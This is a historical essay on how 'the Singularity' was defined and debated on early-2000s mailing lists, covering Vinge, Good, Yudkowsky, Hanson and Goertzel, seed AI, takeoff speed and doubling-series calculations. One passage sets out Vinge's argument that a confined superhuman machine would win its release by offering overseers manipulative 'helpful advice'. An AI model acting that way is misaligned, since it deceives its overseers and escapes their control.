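# The "Singularity" in early 2000s AGI discussions and its assumptions about self-improving machines

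## Where the word came from and who was using it around 2000

On the Internet mailing lists where people discussed general machine intelligence around 2000, "the Singularity" usually meant the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and whatever followed from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote more on the subject than almost anyone else on the lists, defined it that way in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). The definition does not require a thinking machine. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a bulletin from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, lists artificial intelligence as the most often mentioned route, alongside brain-computer interfaces, biological and genetic enhancement of the brain, and uploading, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the copy on a computer.

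Others on the same lists used the word differently. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might use it to mean "a drastic global change brought about by accelerated technological progress", without a superhuman mind being central to it. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, a page of answers for newcomers, Gordon Worley defined the Singularity as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast, but a few lines later he called it a turning point in the history of the universe, and then a kind of horizon. When a newcomer asked in August 1999 what people meant by "surviving" the Singularity, Eugene Leitl answered that the times might get too interesting for "monkeys" to live through, and that getting there meant crossing "a sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky disagreed in his reply, *Re: Singularity?* (1999). He thought that, given the right software and an automated laboratory, it would all be over before anyone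 had time to panic.

Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* appeared in 1993, and the list debates ran from about 1996 to 2005. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which introduced many later readers to the word, came out in 2005, so nobody arguing on the lists in 2000 was responding to it.

### The word before the lists

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density and break down. An event horizon surrounds that centre, and no light from inside it can escape, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Writers on technology borrowed both ideas, using "singularity" to mean growth that runs to infinity or a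 limit on what anyone can know in advance. An event could easily fit one of these meanings without fitting the other.

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word to technology, though the evidence is second-hand. In 1958, the year after von Neumann died, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark was not about thinking machines.

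The idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He did not call any of this a singularity. His argument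 also starts with a machine that already surpasses humans, whereas many people on the lists hoped to start with a "seed AI", a program below human level that could redesign itself and use each gain to redesign itself better.

Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied the word to Good's idea. He used it in 1982 at a meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and in print in 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. There he compared the transition that would follow the creation of greater intelligences to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He did not think rapid progress alone deserved the name. In his 1993 essay, he argued that superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable. The essay spread widely online, and Worley recommended it to newcomers as the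 paper that had started people thinking about the subject.

Some list members nonetheless took the mathematical picture literally. A November 1996 letter headed *Nanotechnology* contains a "Quick Intro To The Singularity" in six numbered lines. It starts from the premise that computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research themselves, these become eighteen *subjective* months, as experienced by the machine, so a machine running twice as fast needs only nine calendar months for the next doubling. The one after that takes four and a half months, and so on. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so the letter has computing power going to infinity three years after computers match human researchers. The letter puts the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12, a gap of a hundred thousand times, or just under seventeen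 doublings. At eighteen months each, those doublings take about twenty-five years, and adding the final three years gives a date of "approximately 2025".

Worley gave a similar example with processors: an AI designs a chip twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next in half the time. The infinity in both versions comes from assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and that no physical limit intervenes. Worley seems to have noticed this problem, since he immediately added that the Singularity was "not quite so simple" and turned to the horizon comparison. Defining the Singularity as the creation of a greater intelligence avoids the problem, because that definition doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

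Yudkowsky was also strict about the word because he expected that the idea, if it became public, would attract people who identified the Singularity with a religious apocalypse. He wanted to keep the term for "a natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". People could believe that this event would set off Armageddon, he thought, but they should use separate words for the two. He even required a change of hardware, so that a brilliant new personal philosophy would not count as greater-than-human intelligence.

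### The lists and the people on them

The oldest of the lists was the Extropians list, which began in 1991 among the circle around the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the archives now online begin in 1996. The list was general, and a single day's mail might cover nanotechnology, cryonics, anarcho-capitalist ethics, the far future and the Singularity.

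Four people who wrote there appear throughout the debate. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, at seventeen. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, ran AI projects, first at the company Webmind and then under the name Novamente. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, collected the list's September 1998 debate on Vinge's idea. His later argument with Yudkowsky fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP, asked in the 1998 debate whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

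By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a place to work on the Singularity as a practical project. In his announcement *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he praised the Extropians list for "sparkles of concentrated future shock" and relayed three recurring complaints about it: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. The new list admitted members only by approval. He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and because the movement had more brains than money, he was ready to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. The rules excluded philosophy, ethics, debate about whether a given future was desirable in principle, and debate about the Singularity itself. Members who wanted to argue about these things were to go back to the Extropians list, which is one reason so much of the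 surviving argument is there.

The charter gives the list's launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and some later accounts may have followed it, but the month should be April. Yudkowsky posted the announcement on 5 April and asked people not to write to the list before 11 April, which was a Sunday (11 March was a Thursday). On 9 April, in *Singularitarians policy*, he promised to raise a question with the members once the list opened.

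The list's name used "Singularitarian" in a new sense. An older definition, not Yudkowsky's own, described a Singularitarian as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky changed it to mean someone who acts to increase the chance of a singularity, which excluded people who only thought one was likely.

SL4 became the most important list for the argument. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale ranking future technologies by how strange they seemed. Level zero is the technology of ordinary life, level two includes the exploration of the galaxy, and level four includes the Singularity and minds far beyond the human. A person's own level is the highest one they can contemplate without shock. In a message of October 2000,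 Yudkowsky explained that the scale measured what people could "take in stride", not what they knew about. He put New Agers at around minus three because pyramids could still impress them. He conceded that nearly everyone had begun using the levels to describe what fascinated them. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* gave a rough test of a reader's level, which is that lower levels seem boring and higher ones look flaky.

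The name therefore meant that subscribers were supposed to be past astonishment at superhuman machines and ready to discuss how such machines might work. Yudkowsky, inviting Extropians to an online chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. One early subscriber, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, remembers it as an offshoot of the Extropians list where people discussed all kinds of wild ideas, the main one being general AI. SL4 also had a more select audience than the Extropians list, and agreement among people who had accepted the premise of superhuman machines before joining is weak evidence for it.

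In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. He had earlier written *The Plan to Singularity*, which he meant as a complete path to the Singularity and intended to spend his life carrying out. The institute's creation made much of that plan obsolete.

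Goertzel started his own list for people designing general AI systems. He later remembered founding it in 2004, along with a separate Singularity list, but he must have started the AI list about two years earlier. Its archive contains his reply (Goertzel 2002) to a message of 2 November 2002, in a discussion already well under way.

### "Real AI", "seed AI" and the arrival of "AGI"

The kind of AI under discussion did not yet have a settled name. Yudkowsky's 2000 design document was titled *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and in a message that October he wrote of a "transhuman Friendly AI". "Friendly AI" was his term for an AI designed so that its goals stay benevolent while it improves itself. Goertzel, looking for programmers in *New Novamente team members sought* (2002), promised the readers of SL4 "a 'Real AI'" and a seed AI capable of initiating a hard takeoff. A takeoff is the rise from roughly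 human ability to superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, and a soft one takes years to decades. Recursive self-improvement, in which the system being improved also does the improving, was supposed to drive the takeoff.

Most AI researchers in 2000 built programs for one task, such as playing chess. Goertzel called this "narrow AI", and he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on the broader kind. Its provisional title, "Real AI", was a jab at the rest of the profession, and by his account in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* he thought it too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives in "2002 or so", and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to the other suggestions, and he liked its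 echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are meant to measure. Kurzweil's term at the time, "strong AI", implied that existing programs were "weak", and philosophers already used it for a different claim, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase before Legg did, in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel learned of this some years afterwards, and no earlier use has come to light. In *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, dated 23 December 2001, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss invited Extropians to hear about his company's "AGI model", spelling out the abbreviation in brackets for readers who would not know it. If Goertzel's date for Legg's suggestion is right, Voss was also using the term before Legg proposed it. Goertzel has since acknowledged that each of them may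 think he invented it.

The name changed gradually, even in Goertzel's own circle. His *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*, dated 20 May 2002, uses both "artificial general intelligence" and "AGI". But the title page of Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter for the book, gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, with the new name only in the subtitle. Yudkowsky used the same title on the Extropians list in November.

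What Goertzel meant by the term is fairly clear from his messages that autumn. Unlike a narrow program, which solves problems people have specified for it, a general one can handle many kinds of problem, including new kinds that nobody has formulated in advance. He defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", which makes generality a matter of degree. He argued that a program with unlimited memory and speed could search all possible programs for the one that best achieves its goals, so the whole difficulty of building AGI is doing well with limited time and memory. Any finite system, however adaptable, can solve only a vanishingly small share of the problems that can be posed mathematically.

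The book finally appeared in 2007 as *Artificial general intelligence*, which had been its subtitle. In it, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that the field had never had a name and that they were now giving it one, though people on the lists had been calling it AGI for more than five years.

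## Vinge's claim that superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He presented the essay at a NASA symposium in March 1993, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly different version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), that winter. Five years later, Hanson gathered a group of critics, who most often attacked the claim that nobody could predict what would come after the Singularity.

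### The argument of 1993

Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that they amount to one superhuman mind. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Having several possible routes made him more confident that it would happen, since any one of them would be enough.

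Vinge based his dates on progress in hardware. Computers, networks and interfaces improve as chips do, and chips had improved along a steady curve for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

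The remaining gap in hardware was less certain. At a workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a gap of a thousand would close in fifteen years and a gap of ten billion in about fifty, well after 2030. Vinge thought that if the gap was that large, the Singularity might never come, because designing better chips would become too complex to automate and hardware would level off in the early 2000s. Hardware did not level off, and in *The Technological Singularity*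 (2010), the notes for a talk to AI researchers, he observed that computers had reached petaflops (10^15 operations per second) and were still on Moravec's schedule.

Vinge argued for a fast transition by comparing it with evolution. Animals solve new problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests each solution in the world. Humans can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines that ran such tests even faster would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. Like Good, he expected superhuman minds to produce better ones, each in less time than the last. He thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

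Vinge thought science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to run into the problem of prediction. Those who extrapolated carefully from existing technology had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but the wall was getting closer. An author can work out how a spaceship might fly without having flown one, but has to think a character's thoughts to write them down.

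Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable depends on what he called "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind from ours. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely runs faster, whose thoughts a person could follow given enough time. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he still described the era he called unknowable in some detail. He expected such minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thought ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume separate and unchanging minds.

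Vinge argued that even a weakly superhuman machine would escape from any confinement. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines and using their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners of masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoners, long enough to think of "helpful advice" that would lead to their release. Vinge also doubted that rules built into the machine would help. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more capable machine. He rejected bans for much the same reason, since anyone who gave up an advance in automation would only let somebody else have it first.

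Vinge thought people could still influence how the Singularity began, and he recommended more attention to Intelligence Amplification, or IA, which meant using networks and interfaces to make people smarter instead of building a separate mind. He thought IA was very likely easier, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. His suggestions included chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer, and direct links to the brain, where even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. He had hoped to show that IA was also safer, but reported that he could not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite" with aggression evolved over millions of years, whereas a machine designed from scratch might turn out more benign. He felt sure only that IA might give people more options.

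### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined the idea critically. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people, among them Good, Drexler and Moravec, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied. Anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

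In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that the creation of superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress went on for "another few years", and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said several times that nothing had to become infinite, and he conceded that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was to imply otherwise. His position therefore differed from the kind of calculation in the 1996 *Nanotechnology* letter, where computing power reaches infinity on a particular date. He also called "verticality", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a near-instant rise in the pace of progress, "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

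Hanson thought the main remaining disagreement was about timing. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the list, he wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman minds might appear over the next billion years and make a world we can hardly imagine. Vinge expected them within decades, and thought they would transform the world within a few years after that. The only support Hanson could find for this was the comparison with evolution, which he paraphrased as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900 while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much change in economic growth.

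Finney defended Vinge on the Extropians email list (1998). Computers might contribute little until their total power overtook that of all human brains, he suggested, and a great deal afterwards. Hanson replied that even if this were the right way to think about growth, it would give a doubling perhaps every two years. That is several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. (Hanson also argued about speed with Yudkowsky that fortnight, over a different model.)

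On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge warned that betting on the possible outcomes was "really foolish", but ranked them anyway. Vinge thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning through systems of many small networked processors, which he later pictured as spread through people's bodies and everything they make. He ranked second the outcome in which there is no Singularity because programmers never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification (IA) tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its technology as a single organism, which Vinge expected to involve a very gentle takeoff. He did not rank conventional AI, the route that people on the lists mentioned most often, although elsewhere in the message he said it had a high possibility of a hard takeoff. He gave no probabilities,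 so it is unclear how much more likely he thought the first outcome was than the second.

Hanson gave up about half an hour later, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to discuss, but Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic views on how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would come, but they were not part of the concept, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them.

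Hanson was right about speed. Vinge offered an analogy with a single past event and never said how much faster progress should become for a given increase in intelligence. The complaint is weaker against the claim that superhuman intelligence is coming, because Vinge gave dates for it and could be proved wrong. His claim that the future would become "less understandable" is vaguer, as two other posts to the list show. Damien Sullivan argued that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the Singularity had already happened, because language, money, writing and law let people form companies that build things no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. Michael Lorrey argued that it would never happen, because people's ability to imagine the future grows along with their intelligence and the horizon moves ahead of them. Both used the idea of a limit on understanding without requiring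 a new kind of mind. Vinge did require one, but readers could not tell from his two short claims when understanding had been lost.

Yudkowsky thought everyone saw the Singularity through their own profession. He posted this argument as a mock chapter of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to Vinge, a mathematician, as self-referential and unknowable, and to Hanson, an economist, as a revolution that will be rapid but knowable like all the others.

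### Insects, goldfish and people

In a common analogy, posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects, so nobody could hope to understand them. Finney argued that insects are a poor guide to how a creature that does understand things would fare, because they probably don't understand anything, including humans. He thought it fairer to ask whether the picture of the world built into an insect's instincts still works when the insect meets a person. It often does, for the few things the instincts cover. A butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals, for example, is the right response to a person trying to catch it, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people. By the same reasoning, we might predict some simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their mental lives. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might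 supply such predictions.

The argument defeats the claim that nothing at all is predictable, but it offers limited reassurance. Instincts fit human behaviour where natural selection had many generations to adjust them, or where humans happened to act like other large animals. People dealing with the first superhuman mind would have had no such chance to adapt. Finney's examples are also limited to insects that did well. Locusts have no instinct that prepares them for being sprayed with pesticide from an aircraft, although little else that humans do matters more to them, because no other animal had ever done such a thing. Vinge expected superhuman minds to do many things that nobody had done before, so human instincts could fail in the same way.

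Vinge's favourite example was the goldfish, which can never understand what people are doing. Hanson answered that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more modest picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but would draw on a vast amount of unconscious work. Such a mind would seem to us like someone with extraordinarily good intuition.

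The strong version of the claim, that superhumans would be as unknowable to us as we are to goldfish, does not hold as a general rule. Vinge contradicted it himself whenever he predicted that a confined machine would escape or that competition would continue. He also agreed that some clearly stated goals would remain unattainable even for superhumans. In 1993 he urged people to choose the starting conditions carefully, comparing the event to an avalanche that small things can trigger. That advice makes sense only if someone can know at least a little about where different starting conditions would lead.

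Vinge's claim still holds in a narrower sense, since an unaided person cannot in general foresee the particular plans and inventions of a much more capable mind. Someone playing chess against a far stronger program can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. Even that prediction depends on knowing the program's goal, which the rules of chess fix in advance. Nothing guarantees that anyone would know the goals of a superhuman mind.

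The mild version of Vinge's claim, that superhuman intelligence would make the future "qualitatively less understandable", mostly holds up, partly because it is so modest. Hanson found it hard to object to. Vinge thought it "still very credible", and it was the least he was prepared to claim.

Whether the future is unpredictable also depends on who is trying to predict it. In an interview that Orban recorded in 2008 and published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalled a conversation with Moravec at the 1982 AI conference. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He intended to "ride that curve" himself, becoming more intelligent as the machines did, so the transition would look smooth to him. In 1998 Vinge had conceded to the list that "horizon" would be the better term for a person who becomes greater than human. He still disliked it because it suggests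 that the same person arrives on the other side. One could call a human child an enhanced four-cell embryo, but he thought the change was too great for that description.

Hanson also made the more practical objection that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many clever people from thinking past a certain point. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff.

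### Hard takeoff as "a Very Bad Thing"

In his later writing Vinge paid more attention to how long the transition would take, because this decides whether people would have any time to act. In 1998 he had told the commentators that he hoped for a slow transition, which would be "ever so much safer", but in the same month he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. In 2003 he annotated the 1993 essay for a reprint, published as *Technological Singularity* (2013). In the notes he kept the window of 2005 to 2030, and he now defined a hard takeoff as one lasting a few hundred hours and a soft takeoff as one lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. The most nightmarish case he could think of was an arms race between two states, with the equivalent of decades of espionage compressed into the last few hours.

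By September 2005 Vinge had shortened his estimate of a hard takeoff to perhaps less than a hundred hours, with no obvious warning signs. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* includes a part headed "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing". He thought such an event would resemble a natural disaster more than a social or technological change, and was quite possibly "beyond any rational planning". It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as an unintended marketing coup, or at the climax of an arms race. He found reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff and very few about a hard one. His 1993 claim of unpredictability had mostly concerned what would happen after superhuman intelligence appeared. A hard takeoff without warning signs would also prevent people from seeing the event coming, which is worse for anyone who hopes to steer it.

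This gave Vinge a new argument for amplifying human intelligence. In 1993 he had recommended it without being able to show that it was safer. In 2005 he proposed it as a way to try for a soft takeoff, since researchers with amplified minds could keep up as events accelerated, and the Internet could bring in huge numbers of thoughtful people. He granted that this might not slow the transition at all. He also took seriously his friend Mike Gannis's objection that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive, a worry Vinge himself had raised in 1993. His remedies were to encourage public research, because nobody could ban secret military research, and to let as many people as possible benefit from it. Neither removes the baggage, though spreading the benefits widely would make it harder for a small elite to get far ahead.

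Vinge had meanwhile become more interested in the possibility that no Singularity would come. In the 2003 notes he said that the original essay had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, that people might have all the hardware they needed but never manage to organise it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. One scenario in his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* describes a world where hardware and software have stopped advancing, and programmers must choose between searching through old code and rewriting what already exists.

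Vinge described a future without a Singularity most fully in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). In this scenario, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, so customers stop asking for faster chips that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier may be in sight. Research that depended on better computers then stagnates too. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured old nerds in retirement homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. Such a future would be more predictable than one with a Singularity, and planning beyond the next fifty years would become worthwhile again. He considered a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age, and saw self-sufficient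 settlements away from Earth as humanity's best hope of long-term survival.

None of this changed his main forecast, that the Singularity was the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome for the near future. He left open the possibility that a war or some other disaster was more likely. After his concessions of 1998, he moved back towards the strong version of the unpredictability claim. In 2007 he said that events after the Singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The following year he told Orban that he probably held the event horizon view more firmly than most people.

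In 2008 Vinge also offered newer evidence for a hard takeoff. A passage from his essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted by Gizmodo, cites the Slammer worm, malicious code that had spread across the Internet in 2003. In the interview with Orban, Vinge recalled that it had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in about twenty minutes. The example shows how fast a finished program can copy itself across a network, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast a mind could improve, since the worm did not have to invent anything as it spread. Vinge said only that a hard takeoff was imaginable, and that most of his friends who discussed the subject thought it terribly unlikely.

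By his 2010 talk, Vinge was no longer sure that the rise of humans was the best precedent, and thought the Cambrian explosion might be closer to what was happening. About half a billion years ago, that explosion produced a great variety of complex animals within a few million years. If many kinds of mind were about to appear in the same way, he wanted to know whether the earliest ones would block the rest. He suggested that the new minds might have a reason to keep ordinary humans around, as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. He kept his predicted dates for the Singularity, and said that nobody had learned more since 1993 about the world after it. Vinge died in March 2024, more than six years before the end of the period he had predicted.

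## The mailing-list view that a self-improving machine would bring the Singularity

Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, any of which he thought would be enough. Yudkowsky and the people who agreed with him on the lists expected an AI that redesigns itself to get there first. In a September 1998 reply to Finney, Yudkowsky argued that enhancing human intelligence is a "two-stage cycle", in which people develop a technology and the technology then makes people smarter, while an AI that improves AI needs only one step. He also said that the surgical methods he had written about would need years of preparation and would work properly only on people who started in infancy.

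Yudkowsky claimed in November 1999 to have invented the term "seed AI", which he defined in the same exchange as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Rob Harris, who had dismissed talk of a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis as "crap", asked how anyone was going to make a program "understand" something. The question was fair, because ordinary programs already rewrite code without understanding it. Yudkowsky referred Harris to a section of his design document.

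### How a seed AI would improve itself

An optimising compiler is an ordinary program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. It can also process its own code. The new copy runs faster but follows the same rules, so repeating the process gains almost nothing, whereas a seed AI would also have to improve the rules.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described how self-improvement might begin. A young seed AI would be too weak to understand itself as a whole, so its programmers would give it small parts to work on, with a simple measure of success for each. It might start with the routine that recalls concepts from memory, scoring it by how quickly a concept arrives and how useful the concept turns out to be. The AI would write a different routine, test it against the old one, and keep the better of the two.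 If its own work or its programmers' later made it smarter, it could return to the routine and improve it again.

A few return visits like this don't amount to a runaway. While the AI has rewritten only a few of its parts, one improvement may lead to a second and the second to nothing, and human programmers still do most of the work. Yudkowsky divided the growth of self-improvement into four stages:

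1. The AI has a fixed set of routines, like a compiler, and stops once it has applied them everywhere.
2. It can search for improvements, but each further gain costs exponentially more computing power.
3. It understands programming well enough that it nearly always has some improvement in view, though only the programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds.
4. Its own changes sometimes make it smart enough to see new kinds of improvement.

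He ended the list at the fourth stage because what came next was "generally considered taboo" among AI researchers, but he went on to discuss it. The next stage was "open-ended self-improvement", where the AI no longer needs programmers. By the time it has made every improvement it can find, those improvements have made it smart enough to find more. He compared this to a ladder on which each rung gives a view of enough handholds to reach the next.

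Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, because knowing some things makes it easier to learn others, but the brains doing the learning have stayed the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the gains also change whatever is doing the improving, and he thought nothing in nature had ever worked this way. In February 2002, Goertzel proposed a finer division on SL4. Human brains can learn better ways of learning while their basic mechanisms stay fixed. A brain with more access to itself might adjust its own neurotransmitters, or rebuild itself from the molecules up. Yudkowsky answered that the first case was weak self-improvement and the other two were strong.

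Yudkowsky warned that nobody could use the growth of human culture to predict the progress of a seed AI, which might improve more slowly than exponentially at first and faster than exponentially later. He also warned against treating self-improvement as "a cheap way to achieve AI". Most of the 2002 paper discusses the general intelligence a program would need before it could improve itself significantly.

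### Why it would not stop at human level

People who held this view expected a self-improving program to reach human-level intelligence and keep improving. Yudkowsky argued that we see intelligence at the human level because humans are the first species clever enough to ask about it, which doesn't make that level a natural limit. If intelligence has limits, he thought it would be "an astonishing coincidence" for them to lie exactly there.

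He also expected an AI to have advantages over humans. Neurons fire at most about two hundred times a second, while the chips of 2002 could carry out billions of steps one after another. He compared programming without a built-in sense for code to painting blind, and thought an AI could have such a sense, as people have vision. An AI could also add hardware. He estimated that the prefrontal cortex grew sixfold over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, while computing power, doubling every eighteen months, would grow sixfold in 3.9 years. He concluded that a machine with these advantages and an otherwise human mind would be well beyond human, and that "human-equivalent" AI would be too unbalanced to last long.

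Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, made the main objection in the 1998 debate on Vinge. He was sure that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would jump straight from there to vast superintelligence. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, and strengthened it by adding that humans all have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that every mind gets stuck at about that level. This fitted Yudkowsky's own "Algernon's Law", which he had introduced to the Extropians list in *Sites* (1996). The law states that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage.

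He answered that genes and development wire people's brains, so human intelligence has never been able to work on its own design, and one can infer little from its present level about a system that could. He expected an AI to get stuck earlier, when it could tune its existing parts but did not yet understand its own architecture well enough to invent new ones. He guessed that once it got past that point, it would rise sharply and pass the human level on the way. But he said several times that More could be right.

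The argument from coincidence is a good reason to doubt that AI would stop at the human level, but it does not show that AI would pass that level quickly. A program that improved slowly for fifty years would also pass it without stopping. To argue for a sudden rise, Yudkowsky also needed a claim about how fast the program would improve.

### The doubling series

Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" contains the simplest argument about rates. Yudkowsky announced it in 1996 as an attempt to emphasize how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, but it also includes a version of the calculation in the 1996 *Nanotechnology* letter, with two years per doubling instead of eighteen months. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had made a similar argument in 1985.

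If the AIs begin at human speed and move onto each new generation of computers that they design, the doublings take a total of

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

Ten doublings, a speed-up of about a thousand, would be complete a day and a half before the four years ended. The infinitely many remaining doublings would have to fit into that day and a half.

The infinity disappears if any part of the cycle takes a fixed time. If, after each round of research, a factory needs half a year to build the new machines, however fast their designers think, the intervals become 2.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75 years, and then level off towards half a year. A thousandfold speed-up now takes nine years and a millionfold one takes fourteen. In the long run speed quadruples every year, which is extremely fast, but this is ordinary exponential growth and never reaches infinity. By the tenth doubling, research takes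 less than two days and the factory takes the rest of the time, so faster thinking hardly shortens the cycle.

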